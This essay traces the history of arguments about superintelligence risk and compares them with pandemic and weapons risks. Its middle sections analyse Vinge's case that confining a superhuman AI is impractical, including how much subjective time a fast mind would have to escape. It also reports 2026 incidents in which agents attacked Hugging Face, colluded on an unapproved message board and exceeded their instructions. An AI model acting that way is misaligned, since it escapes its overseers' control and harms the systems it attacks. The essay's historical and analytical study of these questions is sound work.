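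His examples came from governments. He expected large organisations to use automatic speech recognition to listen to telephone calls, and pointed to a 1975 newspaper report that the US National Security Agency was already using computers to sort through other messages leaving the country. *Good Data Going Bad* (Tebbutt, 1984) retells his account of American bombing raids on Cambodia. A local computer replaced the coordinates of the forbidden targets with permitted ones in Vietnam before sending the details to the Pentagon. The Pentagon's computer then produced summaries showing no such raids, and people believed them because a computer had printed them. The machines did what someone had programmed them to do, but people further up lost the ability to correct the policy because they had stopped checking.

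Tebbutt was writing about a television debate between Weizenbaum and Michie, which he found dreadful. He thought Michie supercilious and Weizenbaum defeated. Yet both men worried about systems that nobody could understand or dismantle. Michie had warned in 1973 about city networks of that kind. His remedy was to make programs explain their reasoning, which Tebbutt thought would at least improve on the computers of the day.

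### What two Stanford reviewers answered

Bruce Buchanan, a computer scientist, thought the first step of the argument was much less simple than it looked. He argued that people sometimes want to be treated anonymously, for example when they vote, and that the argument, taken to its extreme, would mean preferring the worst human judge to the best possible program. Like Michie, he wanted programs that could show how they reached a conclusion, so that a manager could take responsibility for it or overrule it.

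Weizenbaum also wanted scientists to give up some research altogether, in biology as well as computing. In July 1976 he attacked recombinant DNA research in a letter to *Science*, and in the book he asked why anyone should have to give reasons for stopping it. Buchanan replied that if scientists gave no reasons, the public and its representatives could not make informed decisions. This is a serious objection to relinquishment as Weizenbaum presented it, because an agreement to stop depends on persuading other people, and they cannot examine an inner conviction.

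The other reviewer, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, wrote *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, which the *New York Times* accepted but apparently never printed. He agreed that "lazy delegation to machines" of moral decisions could lead to catastrophe, but he did not share Weizenbaum's confidence about which inventions were dangerous. Machines that understood speech, for example, might make mass wiretapping irresistible, but might also free millions of office workers from typing out other people's words.

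Lederberg then suggested that some problems would need programs that grow more complex by themselves, beyond what any author could write out in detail. He thought people should treat such a program as an experiment, "to be validated only by experience", rather than trust it because its designers were clever. AI companies now test their models in much this way. The method works only if people survive the failures, a problem Wiener had raised about a machine that decides when to start a nuclear war.

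### Fredkin and Minsky

Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist at MIT, knew Weizenbaum's argument firsthand. A note from McCarthy implies that Fredkin wrote an internal memo that Weizenbaum quoted in the book without naming its author. Fredkin's own fear was closer to Good's. He told Pamela McCorduck, for her history of AI, *Machines Who Think* (1979), that machines with their own goals would eventually come, whatever people did. He thought it would be very hard to keep a machine enslaved if it was a million times smarter than its owner. Pulling the plug would not help, he said, because a machine that clever could make sure nobody did, whatever its motives.

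That last phrase avoids the weakness in Wiener's comparison with slavery, because it doesn't require the machine to resent anybody. But the "million" is only a figure of speech, since nobody has a unit for measuring how many times smarter one mind is than another.

In 1984, Marvin Minsky returned to Wiener's argument about purpose in an afterword to Vernor Vinge's novella *True Names*. He warned that it is always dangerous to give a servant a goal without understanding how the servant will achieve it. The more methods the servant can choose from, the greater the risk that it will use one its master would have refused. Minsky mentioned W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a couple wish for £200 and receive exactly that amount as compensation for their son's death.

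Minsky added that people would make this mistake knowingly, because working out what they want is hard and a powerful machine would let them skip it. He thought the greatest risk would come from programs designed to make themselves more powerful, because slightly careless design could lead them to put their own goals ahead of people's, perhaps to protect people from themselves. Samuel's reply to Wiener, that a machine is not a genie, answers Minsky no better than it did Wiener. Minsky was a founder of the field, but he published this warning as an afterword to fiction, where few of his colleagues would feel obliged to answer it.

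### Moravec's choice between machines and a virus

Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University accepted that intelligent machines threaten human existence and wanted to build them anyway. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, in a passage lukeprog reprints, he wrote that even machines only as clever as people would have enormous advantages in any competition. But he argued that people have "very little choice" about rushing to build them if their culture is to survive, because sooner or later an unstoppable virus will evolve, an asteroid will hit the earth or the sun will expand. He thought a bigger, more diverse and more competent culture would deal better with such dangers, and one that grew fast enough would have some chance of surviving forever.

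This is an early attempt to weigh AI against a biological danger, and the mathematics of the last claim is sound. If a culture faces a 1% chance of destruction in every century, its chance of lasting 1,000 centuries is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. But if growth halves the danger each century, starting from 1%, the dangers add up to

1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + … = 2%

and the culture has at least a 98% chance of never being destroyed.

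However, this shows only that a culture should grow stronger eventually, and Moravec was defending a rush. The sun will not expand for billions of years, which leaves plenty of time to be careful. The virus is the most urgent item on his list, so the case for hurrying depends largely on it. Suppose that each year brings a chance p of a virus that would kill everyone and that intelligent machines would have stopped. A delay of D years then costs about

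p × D

in added risk, and it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance that the machines themselves destroy humanity by more than that.

Human history gives a rough idea of p. If a natural virus had a 1 in 10,000 chance of wiping out humanity each year, people would have had about two chances in a billion of lasting 200,000 years, and they have lasted at least that long. At 1 in 100,000, the odds are a more believable 14%. At that rate, a 50-year delay exposes humanity to a 1 in 2,000 risk of extinction. Even if crowded cities and air travel make the danger ten times greater, the risk is 1 in 200. Anyone who shares Moravec's view that the machines threaten human existence should accept that risk in exchange for half a century of safety work. The calculation would be different for an engineered virus, but Moravec wrote about one that evolves, and cleverer machines could help people make diseases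 as well as cure them.

Moravec could reply that nobody can delay, because competitors will go ahead. That is a separate argument, which would hold even if there were no viruses. He was also defending the survival of "our culture", which machines might continue after people had gone. A takeover need not be a loss on that view, and no estimate of p will persuade a reader who thinks it would be.

### Vinge's paper for NASA

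Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, first wrote about the singularity in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, according to his own list, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. He gave the full argument at the VISION-21 symposium, held on 30 and 31 March 1993 and sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within 30 years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if such intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030.

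Vinge took the idea of a runaway from Good's intelligence explosion, but thought Good had avoided its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. The comparison is incomplete, since rabbits did not design people and had no say in what people want. The engineer Julius Lukasiewicz had already written in 1974 that merely intelligent people could hardly predict what an ultraintelligent machine would do, though the temptation to speculate seemed irresistible. Vinge also speculated at length, but he made this unpredictability the definition of the singularity.

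He described four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might do the same.
- The connection between people and computers might become so close that the users counted as superhuman.
- Biologists might improve the human brain.

The first three depended largely on better hardware, and Vinge based his dates on its steady improvement. Experts disagreed about how much hardware a mind needs. At a workshop that Thinking Machines, the company Hillis had founded, held in August 1992, a minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of 1,000 of the human brain. Another minority thought they might fall short by a factor of 10 billion. If computing power doubled every 18 months, the first gap would close in about 15 years and the second in about 50, so the two estimates put the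 date only about 35 years apart. Vinge thought the larger gap might mean no singularity at all, because engineers would be unable to manage the complexity of designing ever better chips and progress would level off.

Vinge thought that strengthening human minds was probably the easier route to superintelligence, and he had hoped it would also be the safer one. By the end of *The Coming Technological Singularity* he had doubts about its safety. Enhanced individuals could form a sinister elite, and people carry millions of years of evolved competitiveness. He thought a mind built from scratch might be kinder than one with a core "based on fang and talon", which suggests that the danger in combining humans and machines could come from the human side.

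### Would competition prevent a halt?

Vinge thought it was impossible to stop work on superintelligence. Even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it, he wrote, the work would continue, because each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage. He argued that a ban would only ensure that someone else made these advances first.

This seems to conflict with his belief that nobody could control the result. If the machine is certain to escape, the winner of the race gains nothing by winning, as McCarthy had argued in 1973. Vinge avoids the problem because he was writing about every advance in automation. Each step before the last one helps whoever takes it, and nobody knows which step is the last. He expected even the researchers to be surprised, having thought they were only adjusting some parameters. So the argument depends on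 uncertainty about where the danger begins. If governments could agree on a clear threshold and check that everyone stayed below it, they would have a reason to stop there.

### A mind a million times faster

In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining a superhuman machine with rules or physical barriers, so that people could examine its results and use only the safe ones. Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house and having only limited communication with masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years, he argued, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally set him free.

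At that ratio, a year for the masters is a million years for the prisoner. The same conversion works for shorter times.

| Time for the masters | Time for the prisoner |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 11.6 days |
| 1 minute | 1.9 years |
| 1 hour | 114 years |
| 1 day | about 2,700 years |
| 1 year | 1 million years |

If the prisoner needs five years of his own time to find a way out, his masters have two minutes and 38 seconds to notice. With OpenAI's system for stopping a job within 35 seconds, he would have up to 13 months of his own time after someone ordered the stop.

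But he can't use most of this time to gather information. Suppose a guard takes ten minutes to read each message and reply. The prisoner waits 19 years for every answer and gets at most 48 answers in an eight-hour shift. He has years to prepare each message, but he learns about the guard no faster than the guard writes. Experiments are also slow for him. He would wait almost 1,400 years for a bacterial culture that needs 12 hours to grow.

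Speed alone also helps little with problems that grow exponentially. If every step of a plan offers ten options, each extra step makes the search ten times longer, so a mind a million times faster can search only six steps further in the same time. It would still be far better than people at long calculations, at reading everything it can access and at looking for flaws in a program it can inspect. Looking for flaws matters most for confinement, because many of the barriers are now software.

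Vinge thought superhuman intelligence required more than speed. He called a fast human-like mind "weakly superhuman" and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking, run at high speed, would produce any human insight. Minsky gave speed more weight, writing in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* that it is what distinguishes intelligence, because evolution used a trillion bird-years to discover flight and people needed only hundreds of person-years. His example fits Vinge's view at least as well, since people saved time by reasoning about wings before building them, which is a better method than evolution's rather than a faster version of it.

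Vinge's prisoner has a human mind, so the dog example doesn't count against his thought experiment. But the prisoner also wants to leave and understands his masters, and they act on his advice. Showing that a machine would want to leave takes a separate argument, such as instrumental convergence. The masters could also guard it with other machines that think at the same speed, but they would then have to find out whether they could trust those machines.

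Vinge objected to the other half of Drexler's proposal, building rules into the machine's mind. He thought rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able, so competition would favour the dangerous versions.

### Confinement in 2026

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were far from superintelligent, and they didn't have to persuade anyone to release them. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), reproduced by beSpacific. The report (Greenblatt, 2026) also says that the agents cooperated for several days through an unapproved message board.

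The incident supports Vinge's conclusion more than his reasoning. Confinement failed against much weaker minds than he imagined, and the agents escaped through gaps in the barriers, not by giving their guards brilliant advice. Their numbers partly made up for the speed he had expected. If all of the roughly 1,200 agents had worked throughout the seven days the investigators concentrated on, they would have done 23 years of work in total. But their goal was a high score in a test, the kind of literal-minded goal Minsky described, and freedom was at most a means to it.

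It does not show that confinement is *intrinsically* impractical. People found out, stopped the agents and changed the barriers. The later incident, in which a research model reached an outside chatbot, came from a mistake in the settings, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*, and the monitor that detected it was another AI model. Vinge's analogy of confinement in a house included no such monitor. Still, people had time to repair these barriers because the systems were weak. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November and called the July attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

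### OpenAI's pauses

Vinge's claim that competition would favour abler and more dangerous systems has held up less well, at least over short periods. Despite fierce competition, OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks after the July attack and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. In September it paused training of its most advanced models altogether. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that this followed the disclosure that agents had exceeded their instructions, and that OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. That model was more persistent in completing tasks, but the company was not satisfied about its unauthorised behaviour.

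But OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, less than two weeks after stopping, with its models cut off from the internet. Vinge was writing about stopping for good, so a pause that short is compatible with his view. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it put itself at a competitive disadvantage without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards.

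The company's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, now propose shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. They argue that even a machine with exactly the right goals could escape human control if people could no longer understand what it was doing. Their concern goes beyond Minsky's worry about badly worded wishes and is close to Vinge's fear of minds that are more than just fast.

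Their proposal is meant to supply the threshold that Vinge's argument lacks. OpenAI wants to base it partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories can hardly compare their perplexity figures and that the measure doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot check the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. A rival that distrusts those figures has the same reason to keep going that Vinge gave in 1993.

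## How did Bill Joy's warning of 2000 compare intelligent machines with genetic engineering?

Vinge had argued in 1993 that competition would make it impossible to stop work on superintelligence. Seven years later Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, proposed stopping it anyway, together with parts of two other fields. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) compared intelligent robots with genetic engineering and molecular nanotechnology, the proposed building of products atom by atom with tiny machines. McCarthy and Moravec had compared AI with biological dangers only briefly, but Joy developed the comparison in a long essay in *Wired*, a magazine that usually celebrated new technology.

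### What the three technologies have in common

Joy's worry began in 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar and heard him predict that people would become robots or merge with them. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book, which quoted a passage about people who come to depend on machines so heavily that turning them off "would amount to suicide". Joy then discovered that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy thought Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in his reasoning. Kaczynski had described passive loss of control much as Butler had.

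Joy argued that a bomb explodes only once, but a germ, nanomachine or robot can copy itself. If the number of copies doubled every hour, one would become almost 17 million in a day. Nuclear weapons had also required rare materials and closely guarded information, whereas he thought knowledge alone would be enough for the new technologies. That would let an individual or a small group do what only governments had been able to do.

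Joy expected computers to be a million times as powerful by 2030 as the personal computers of 2000, which is 20 doublings, or one every 18 months. He thought this might be enough for an intelligent robot, and that from there it was "only a small step" to a robot species that makes evolved copies of itself. He had spent 20 years trying to make computers reliable and admitted that they still weren't. He took this as a reason to expect that people would build the robots badly, rather than as a reason to doubt the timetable.

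### Misuse and displacement

Joy conflated the danger that people would deliberately use a technology to kill with the danger that machines would take people's place, whether or not anyone wanted that. He also worried about accidents. The dangers differ considerably among the three technologies.

| Technology | Deliberate misuse | Accident | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic engineering | Joy's main worry: someone releases an engineered plague | A dangerous organism escapes | Hardly applies |
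| Molecular nanotechnology | Devices that attack one region or one group of people | Escaped replicators consume living things ("gray goo") | Only by mindless replicators that crowd out life |
| Robotics | An elite uses its machines against everyone else | Robots behave in ways their designers did not expect | Joy's main worry: a robot species succeeds humanity |

Joy illustrated the danger of an engineered plague with Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist loses his mind after his family is murdered and takes revenge with a new disease. To explain how robots could displace people, he relied on Moravec, who compared robots with the northern mammals that reached South America when the Panama isthmus rose. Those mammals eliminated almost all the marsupials there within a few thousand years. Moravec thought that robot industries in a completely free market would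 similarly displace people, by bidding up the price of energy and space until people could not afford to live.

Joy's point about access supports his fear of a plague much better than his fear of robots, which needed a separate argument. One vengeful biologist might make a virus, but Joy gave no reason to think that one vengeful engineer could make a robot species. To prevent misuse, governments have to keep a technology from a few malicious people, but to prevent displacement by robots they have to restrain everyone, including well-meaning companies with eager customers.

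### Relinquishment and its precedent

Joy doubted that colonising space would offer a way out, because most people would be left behind and their problems might follow those who left. Drexler had proposed a shield of tiny machines that would act as an immune system for the biosphere, but Joy feared that it might attack the biosphere itself. He saw relinquishment as the remaining option, which included "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

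Joy's precedent was the agreement to give up biological weapons. The United States stopped developing them without waiting for other countries, and an international convention followed in 1972. Joy explained that such weapons take enormous effort to create, but rogue states and terrorists can then copy them easily, so a country that develops them adds to the threats against itself. He wanted a similar agreement for the new technologies, with inspections on an unprecedented scale and a code of ethics like the Hippocratic oath for scientists.

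The Biological Weapons Convention is a weaker precedent than Joy made it sound. The Soviet Union signed the convention, which provided for no inspectors, and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. The countries that complied gave up the weapons but kept studying the same germs to make vaccines. Joy was asking for much more, because he wanted companies that expected to make money to give up fields of knowledge. He conceded that the military and commercial uses of the new technologies are hard to separate, and later calls to halt superintelligence face the same difficulty.

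### Brown and Duguid on society's brakes

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a social researcher at Berkeley, replied that April in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (Brown and Duguid, 2000). They compared Joy with the forecasters of the 1950s who expected a nuclear power plant in every home. Those forecasters had looked only at the technology and missed the protesters, regulators and treaties that slowed it drastically. A longer reply, *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001), added that experts in 1974 had predicted some 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century, when there were in fact about 100.

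They also used Thomas Malthus, the economist who argued that population would outrun food. If population doubles every 25 years, it doubles eight times in 200 years, reaching 256 times its original size. Malthus expected food production to grow only ninefold over the same period. In fact, population grew about sixfold, and food kept pace.

Brown and Duguid thought Joy's three technologies had very different prospects. Genetic engineering was real, but the public was already resisting it. One company had earned less than $1 million from licensing StarLink, a genetically engineered corn, and then had to spend hundreds of millions dealing with contaminated crops. Nanotechnology existed mostly as computer simulations. Robots could not learn in any significant way, and computer science was almost as far as ever from matching a five-year-old's language and common sense. They argued that Joy had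 treated catastrophe as only a few steps away in each case, which they called counting "1, 2, 3, . . . one million".

This is a good reply to Joy's timetable, but the corn example does not address his plague. A boycott can ruin a company by taking away its customers, but it would not stop a man bent on revenge from releasing a disease.

Their better argument was that replication depends on surroundings. Artificial replicators work only in carefully controlled conditions, so people can stop them by changing those conditions. A virus that kills too efficiently destroys the hosts it needs, and human hosts can organise against it. This is a strong objection to gray goo but a weaker one to an engineered disease, because the surroundings it needs are human bodies, and there are billions of them. A virus can also be both very contagious and very deadly if it spreads for weeks before its victims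 fall ill.

Brown and Duguid were right about robots for about two decades, but their reasons no longer apply because today's models learn from examples and hold conversations. They had joked that robots would pose no threat until they could survive a committee meeting, engineer a cartel or reach an agreement with one another. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 came close to reaching such an agreement.

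They also cited a conference at MIT, Humanoids 2000, where experts used a scale from zero to five to rate the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings. Their collective answer was zero. Taken literally, that is an extraordinarily confident answer, because "eventually" sets no time limit. But if five meant certainty and the organisers rounded the result to a whole number, zero could cover any probability up to 10%.

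### Kurzweil on defences and lost benefits

Kurzweil accepted more of Joy's warning than most critics did, and often defended Joy against people who thought the technologies impossible. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) ordered the dangers by when he expected them. Engineered germs would come first, because college laboratories would soon be able to make them. Self-replicating nanomachines were at least one decade away and probably more than two. Robots more intelligent than people would come last.

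He objected to giving up whole fields of research, because it would mean telling millions of people with cancer that researchers had cancelled their treatments because someone might misuse the same methods. It would also drive the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on it. Joy had no good answer about the patients. He wrote that near immortality is not the only possible utopia, but most people with cancer are asking for much less than that.

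Max More, a philosopher who promoted human enhancement, argued in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* that a ban could not be enforced. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and relatively easy to detect, so he saw no hope of stopping every company and hidden group from working on something easier to hide. He added that enforcing a ban by coercion would turn a utopian fantasy into a "frightening dystopia".

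Kurzweil favoured what he called fine-grained relinquishment, in which engineers would agree, for example, not to build machines that can replicate in the natural environment. They could also design each machine so that it has to fetch its copying instructions from a secure central server. This would prevent many accidents, but a terrorist would build machines that don't need the server.

To counter deliberate attacks, Kurzweil relied on defences that improve along with the threat. He used computer viruses as a test case. People had feared that viruses would destroy computer networks, but he estimated that the damage they did was worth less than 0.1% of the networks' benefits. He expected people to respond far more intensely to anything lethal.

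The comparison with computer viruses assumes that defenders survive to learn from each attack. Programmers usually repair a flaw after a virus has exploited it. A virus that reaches 1% of computers before the repair arrives is a nuisance, but a germ that killed 1% of people in 2000 would have killed 60 million. Kurzweil's essay is weakest on the last danger he discussed, very intelligent robots. He asked, on Joy's behalf, who could say that they would stay friendly, but he proposed no safeguard designed for them, and it is doubtful that an immune system would stop robots that understood it better than its builders did.

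### The Stanford symposium

Joy, Kurzweil and Moravec had already argued in person on 1 April 2000, at a Stanford symposium called "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" An attendee's report, Ceptual Institute's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000), gives the attendance as 700 to 800. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter organised the symposium and admitted that he had deliberately favoured panelists who were open to the idea that machines could have minds. The panelists therefore mostly argued about when such machines would arrive and what to do about them.

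Hofstadter separated the dangers more clearly than Joy had. According to the unofficial notes in Ceptual Institute's *Robo-Souls ... more* (2000), he described a "High IQ" route to destruction, in which intelligent machines take over, and a "Low IQ" route, in which mindless replicators consume the earth.

Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher, argued against relinquishment on the grounds that people who stop doing research no longer know what they are talking about, the "bad guys" will get the technology anyway, and technology saves lives. He also suggested asking whether a technology favours attack, like nuclear weapons, or defence, like castles. This test is useful because spreading a technology makes people safer if it favours defence and less safe if it favours attack. When Joy asked which side biological weapons favour, Merkle said he wasn't sure, according to Slashdot's *Summary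 Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines*, though the attendee's report has Joy asking about nanotechnology instead. Merkle's uncertainty damaged his case, since relinquishment makes most sense for technologies that favour the attacker.

In the talk transcribed in organism.earth's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*, Moravec expected the first engineered diseases to come from military laboratories. He trusted the world to respond by mobilising a thousand times as many people against a disease as had created it. But those people would also need time. If 100 people catch a disease and the number of cases doubles every five days, there will be about 100 million cases after 100 days, possibly before anyone has a vaccine. Moravec added that people could escape biological dangers by becoming non-biological, but this would mean accepting the displacement that Joy feared as much as a plague.

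Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, answered the symposium's question with "no way". In *Spiritual Robots*, Kelly (2000) argued that one species very rarely replaces another, that new species usually fit in among the old ones, and that comets or internal troubles explain most extinctions. He wanted people to train their machines to be good citizens, as parents train children whom they will one day have to let go. Moravec's marsupials are an obvious counterexample, and so are the many species that humans have wiped out. The extinctions humans caused matter most, because the question is what happens to other species when a much more intelligent one arrives. Unlike machines, children also inherit most of their parents' basic feelings.

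John Holland, a computer scientist, offered the most moderate advice. He doubted that software was improving nearly as fast as hardware, which weakened the case for a robot species by 2030. He recommended forming bodies to regulate and discuss the dangers, like those for nuclear technology, and said the main thing was to avoid irreversible mistakes. Kurzweil made fun of Joy with a fake press release, but he also conceded that some caution was probably wise.

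At another event, Raj Reddy, who had founded the robotics institute where Moravec worked, said he expected none of the predictions by Joy, Kurzweil or Moravec to come true, according to Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia*. He thought society would not invest billions of dollars in robots that exceed human abilities. AI companies have since spent far more than that trying to exceed human abilities, though mostly on software.

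### Bostrom puts the dangers in order

Joy presented the dangers together without ranking them. Nick Bostrom, who had discussed the subject with Joy, ranked them in *Existential Risks* (2002). The paper defined an existential risk as one that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". It listed possible causes of sudden extinction roughly in order of probability, though Bostrom stressed that he meant the order to start a discussion.

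Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first and nuclear war second. The possibility that people live in a computer simulation that someone will shut down came third. A badly programmed superintelligence was fourth, a genetically engineered disease fifth, and natural disease ninth.

Bostrom did not explain why he ranked superintelligence one place above engineered disease, but his descriptions suggest a reason, which is that a plague could easily leave survivors. In his example, a superintelligence given a mathematical problem turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing everyone, including the person who asked. Its objective was misspecified, as in Wiener's bottle factory. If one person in a thousand had survived a worldwide plague in 2002, about six million people would have remained, probably enough to start again. Bostrom listed flawed superintelligence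 again among the disasters in which civilisation continues but loses most of what it could have become.

Nick Bostrom put the total chance of an existential disaster at no less than 25%. Joy had quoted the philosopher John Leslie's estimate of at least 30% for human extinction. Both figures are personal judgements that neither Bostrom nor Leslie could test.

Bostrom did not think governments could ban a profitable technology that needs no rare materials or large factories. He proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that vaccines, for example, arrive before the weapons they protect against. By this reasoning he wanted superintelligence early, even though it was on his list of dangers. He argued that people would have to face its dangers sooner or later, and that it could help them with the others. This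 is a more careful version of Moravec's 1988 argument. It works only if waiting would not make superintelligence much safer, and Bostrom did not show that here.

### Rees and Posner put biology first

Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, reached a wider public with *Our Final Century* (2003), in which he gave civilisation no better than even odds of surviving to 2100. He took the possibility of superintelligent machines seriously and repeated Good's line about the last invention. But he considered engineered disease a much greater danger in the coming decades, because the techniques already existed and a few people could use them, whereas the machines were still speculative. He also bet that a biological attack or accident would cause a million casualties by 2020. COVID-19 killed more than a million people in 2020, but scientists still dispute whether it began with a laboratory accident,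 so it is unclear whether he was right.

Richard Posner, an American federal judge, applied economics to the subject in *Catastrophe* (2004). He discussed superintelligent robots among the possible disasters but chose four others for detailed analysis: asteroid impacts, particle accelerator accidents, global warming and bioterrorism. In effect, he ranked engineered disease above superintelligence, treating robots as the more remote danger while the means of bioterrorism were becoming cheap and widely available.

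One of Posner's methods works backwards from what a government spends. If it is willing to spend up to a sum S each year to remove a danger that would cost L, it is behaving as if the yearly probability were

p = S / L

As a hypothetical example, a government that would spend at most $2 billion to remove the danger of a $2 trillion attack is acting as if the chance of the attack were 1 in 1,000 a year. Anyone who thinks the true chance is higher can argue for more spending. In 2004 governments spent almost nothing on controlling superintelligence, so the same calculation gives a probability close to zero. That result doesn't measure the actual danger, because it reflects only what governments believed or had never considered.

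### Why biology usually came first

People who ranked biology first among the dangers could point to a mechanism that doctors already understood. Viruses kill people, and researchers had already made one deadlier by mistake. Bostrom described how Australian scientists trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice produced a form of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half the vaccinated ones. Scientists suspected that a similar change would make human smallpox deadlier. Nobody in 2002 could describe in comparable detail how a superintelligence would work.

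Biological weapons had also killed people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. In 2001 someone posted anthrax to American journalists and politicians, killing five people. The Soviet weapons programme had shown that a government would prepare such diseases on a large scale, even after promising not to. No superintelligent machine had ever hurt anyone, because none existed. This made biology the better documented danger, but the lack of past harm from superintelligence is little evidence of how one would behave once built.

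The path to harm also looked shorter with genetic engineering. A terrorist who has a contagious and lethal germ only needs to release it. For a superintelligence to cause a disaster, somebody has to build it and give it the wrong goal, and it then has to escape correction and gain enough power to do harm. If each of these four steps has a 50% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the chance of all four is about 6%. If each has an 80% chance, it is about 41%. The risk is therefore hard to judge from the number of steps without some idea of the odds at each one.

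The comparison also depends on whether the disaster in question is mass death or extinction. A germ can kill a million people soon after its release, but to cause extinction it has to reach people on remote islands, in submarines and in sealed shelters. A machine that aimed to get rid of people could keep searching for survivors. Rees bet on a million casualties and put biology first, while Bostrom ranked causes of extinction and put superintelligence slightly ahead, so both could have been right. The organisers of the 2008 Oxford conference asked participants about both mass death and extinction.

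## What odds did the Oxford conference of 2008 give superintelligence beside pandemics and war?

From 17 to 20 July 2008, specialists in different kinds of disaster met at Oxford University's Saïd Business School for the Global Catastrophic Risks conference. Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Cirkovic organised it through the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. They had just edited a book of the same name, and IEET's *Some Pics from the Catastrophic Risk Conference at Oxford* (2008) explains that they wanted to bring some of its contributors together. Participants filled in a questionnaire about the odds of various disasters before 2100, which covered superintelligence as well as pandemics and war. The 1972 poll of computer scientists had covered only machines.

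The conference programme (Global Catastrophic Risks Conference, 2008) lists 21 lectures by astronomers, a virologist, arms control experts, an insurance researcher and others. One lecture concerned AI, and four concerned threats from space or the long-term fate of the universe. According to Reason's *Will Humanity Survive the 21st Century?*, Bostrom opened by saying that the biggest risks all come from people and were probably decades away. The article gives nuclear war, biotech plagues and nanotechnology arms races as examples, but not AI.

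Martin Rees wrote the foreword to Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He again put biology first and expected people to face cheap, lethal engineered germs within 10 to 20 years. He advised readers to keep their minds open, "or at least ajar", to ideas on the fringe of science fiction, including superintelligent machines.

### Germs, bombs and tiny factories

Ali Nouri of Princeton University was more hopeful about biology than Rees was. He acknowledged that scientists had rebuilt the influenza virus that killed 50 million people in 1918, and that such tools were reaching small groups and even individuals. But he argued in the Global Catastrophic Risks Conference's *Lecture Abstracts* (2008) that automation and centralisation in the industry also create opportunities for safeguards. In the United States, for example, anyone who asked a company to synthesise Ebola without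 a licence would be reported to the authorities. This safeguard partly answers Joy's fear that knowledge alone would be enough to make a plague, but it works only as long as an attacker has to order the material from someone else.

William Potter and Gary Ackerman discussed terrorists who might steal a nuclear weapon or build a crude one. Potter cited an estimate that 19 people could build a bomb for about $6 million if they could get 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Ackerman cited one expert who put the chance of a nuclear terrorist attack within ten years at 50%. No attack came, but the estimate also implied a 50% chance of no attack, so the outcome is weak evidence of whether the expert was right.

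Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, expected desktop factories that would use trillions of tiny machines to make almost any product, including weapons. They feared that these weapons would be so powerful that whoever struck first would have an advantage. They also expected the factories to destroy most jobs, and thought a dictator might exploit the unrest. They began by quoting past experts who had wrongly called things such as space travel impossible. This is a weak argument, because many things that experts call impossible really are. These molecular factories remain hypothetical.

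### Yudkowsky's "wild card"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in California, gave the lecture on AI. Reason's *The End of Humanity* reports that he began with a diagram of all possible minds, in which human minds occupied one small dot. He said two AIs could differ from each other far more than people differ from chimpanzees. Like Vinge, he imagined an AI that could think a million times faster than a person.

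Yudkowsky then argued that an AI could read and rewrite its own source code, which would lead to an intelligence explosion. In 1962 Good had imagined people asking a machine to design its successor. Yudkowsky thought nobody would have to ask, because a better mind is useful for almost any goal (an example of instrumental convergence), so it would be hard to build an AI that would not try to improve itself.

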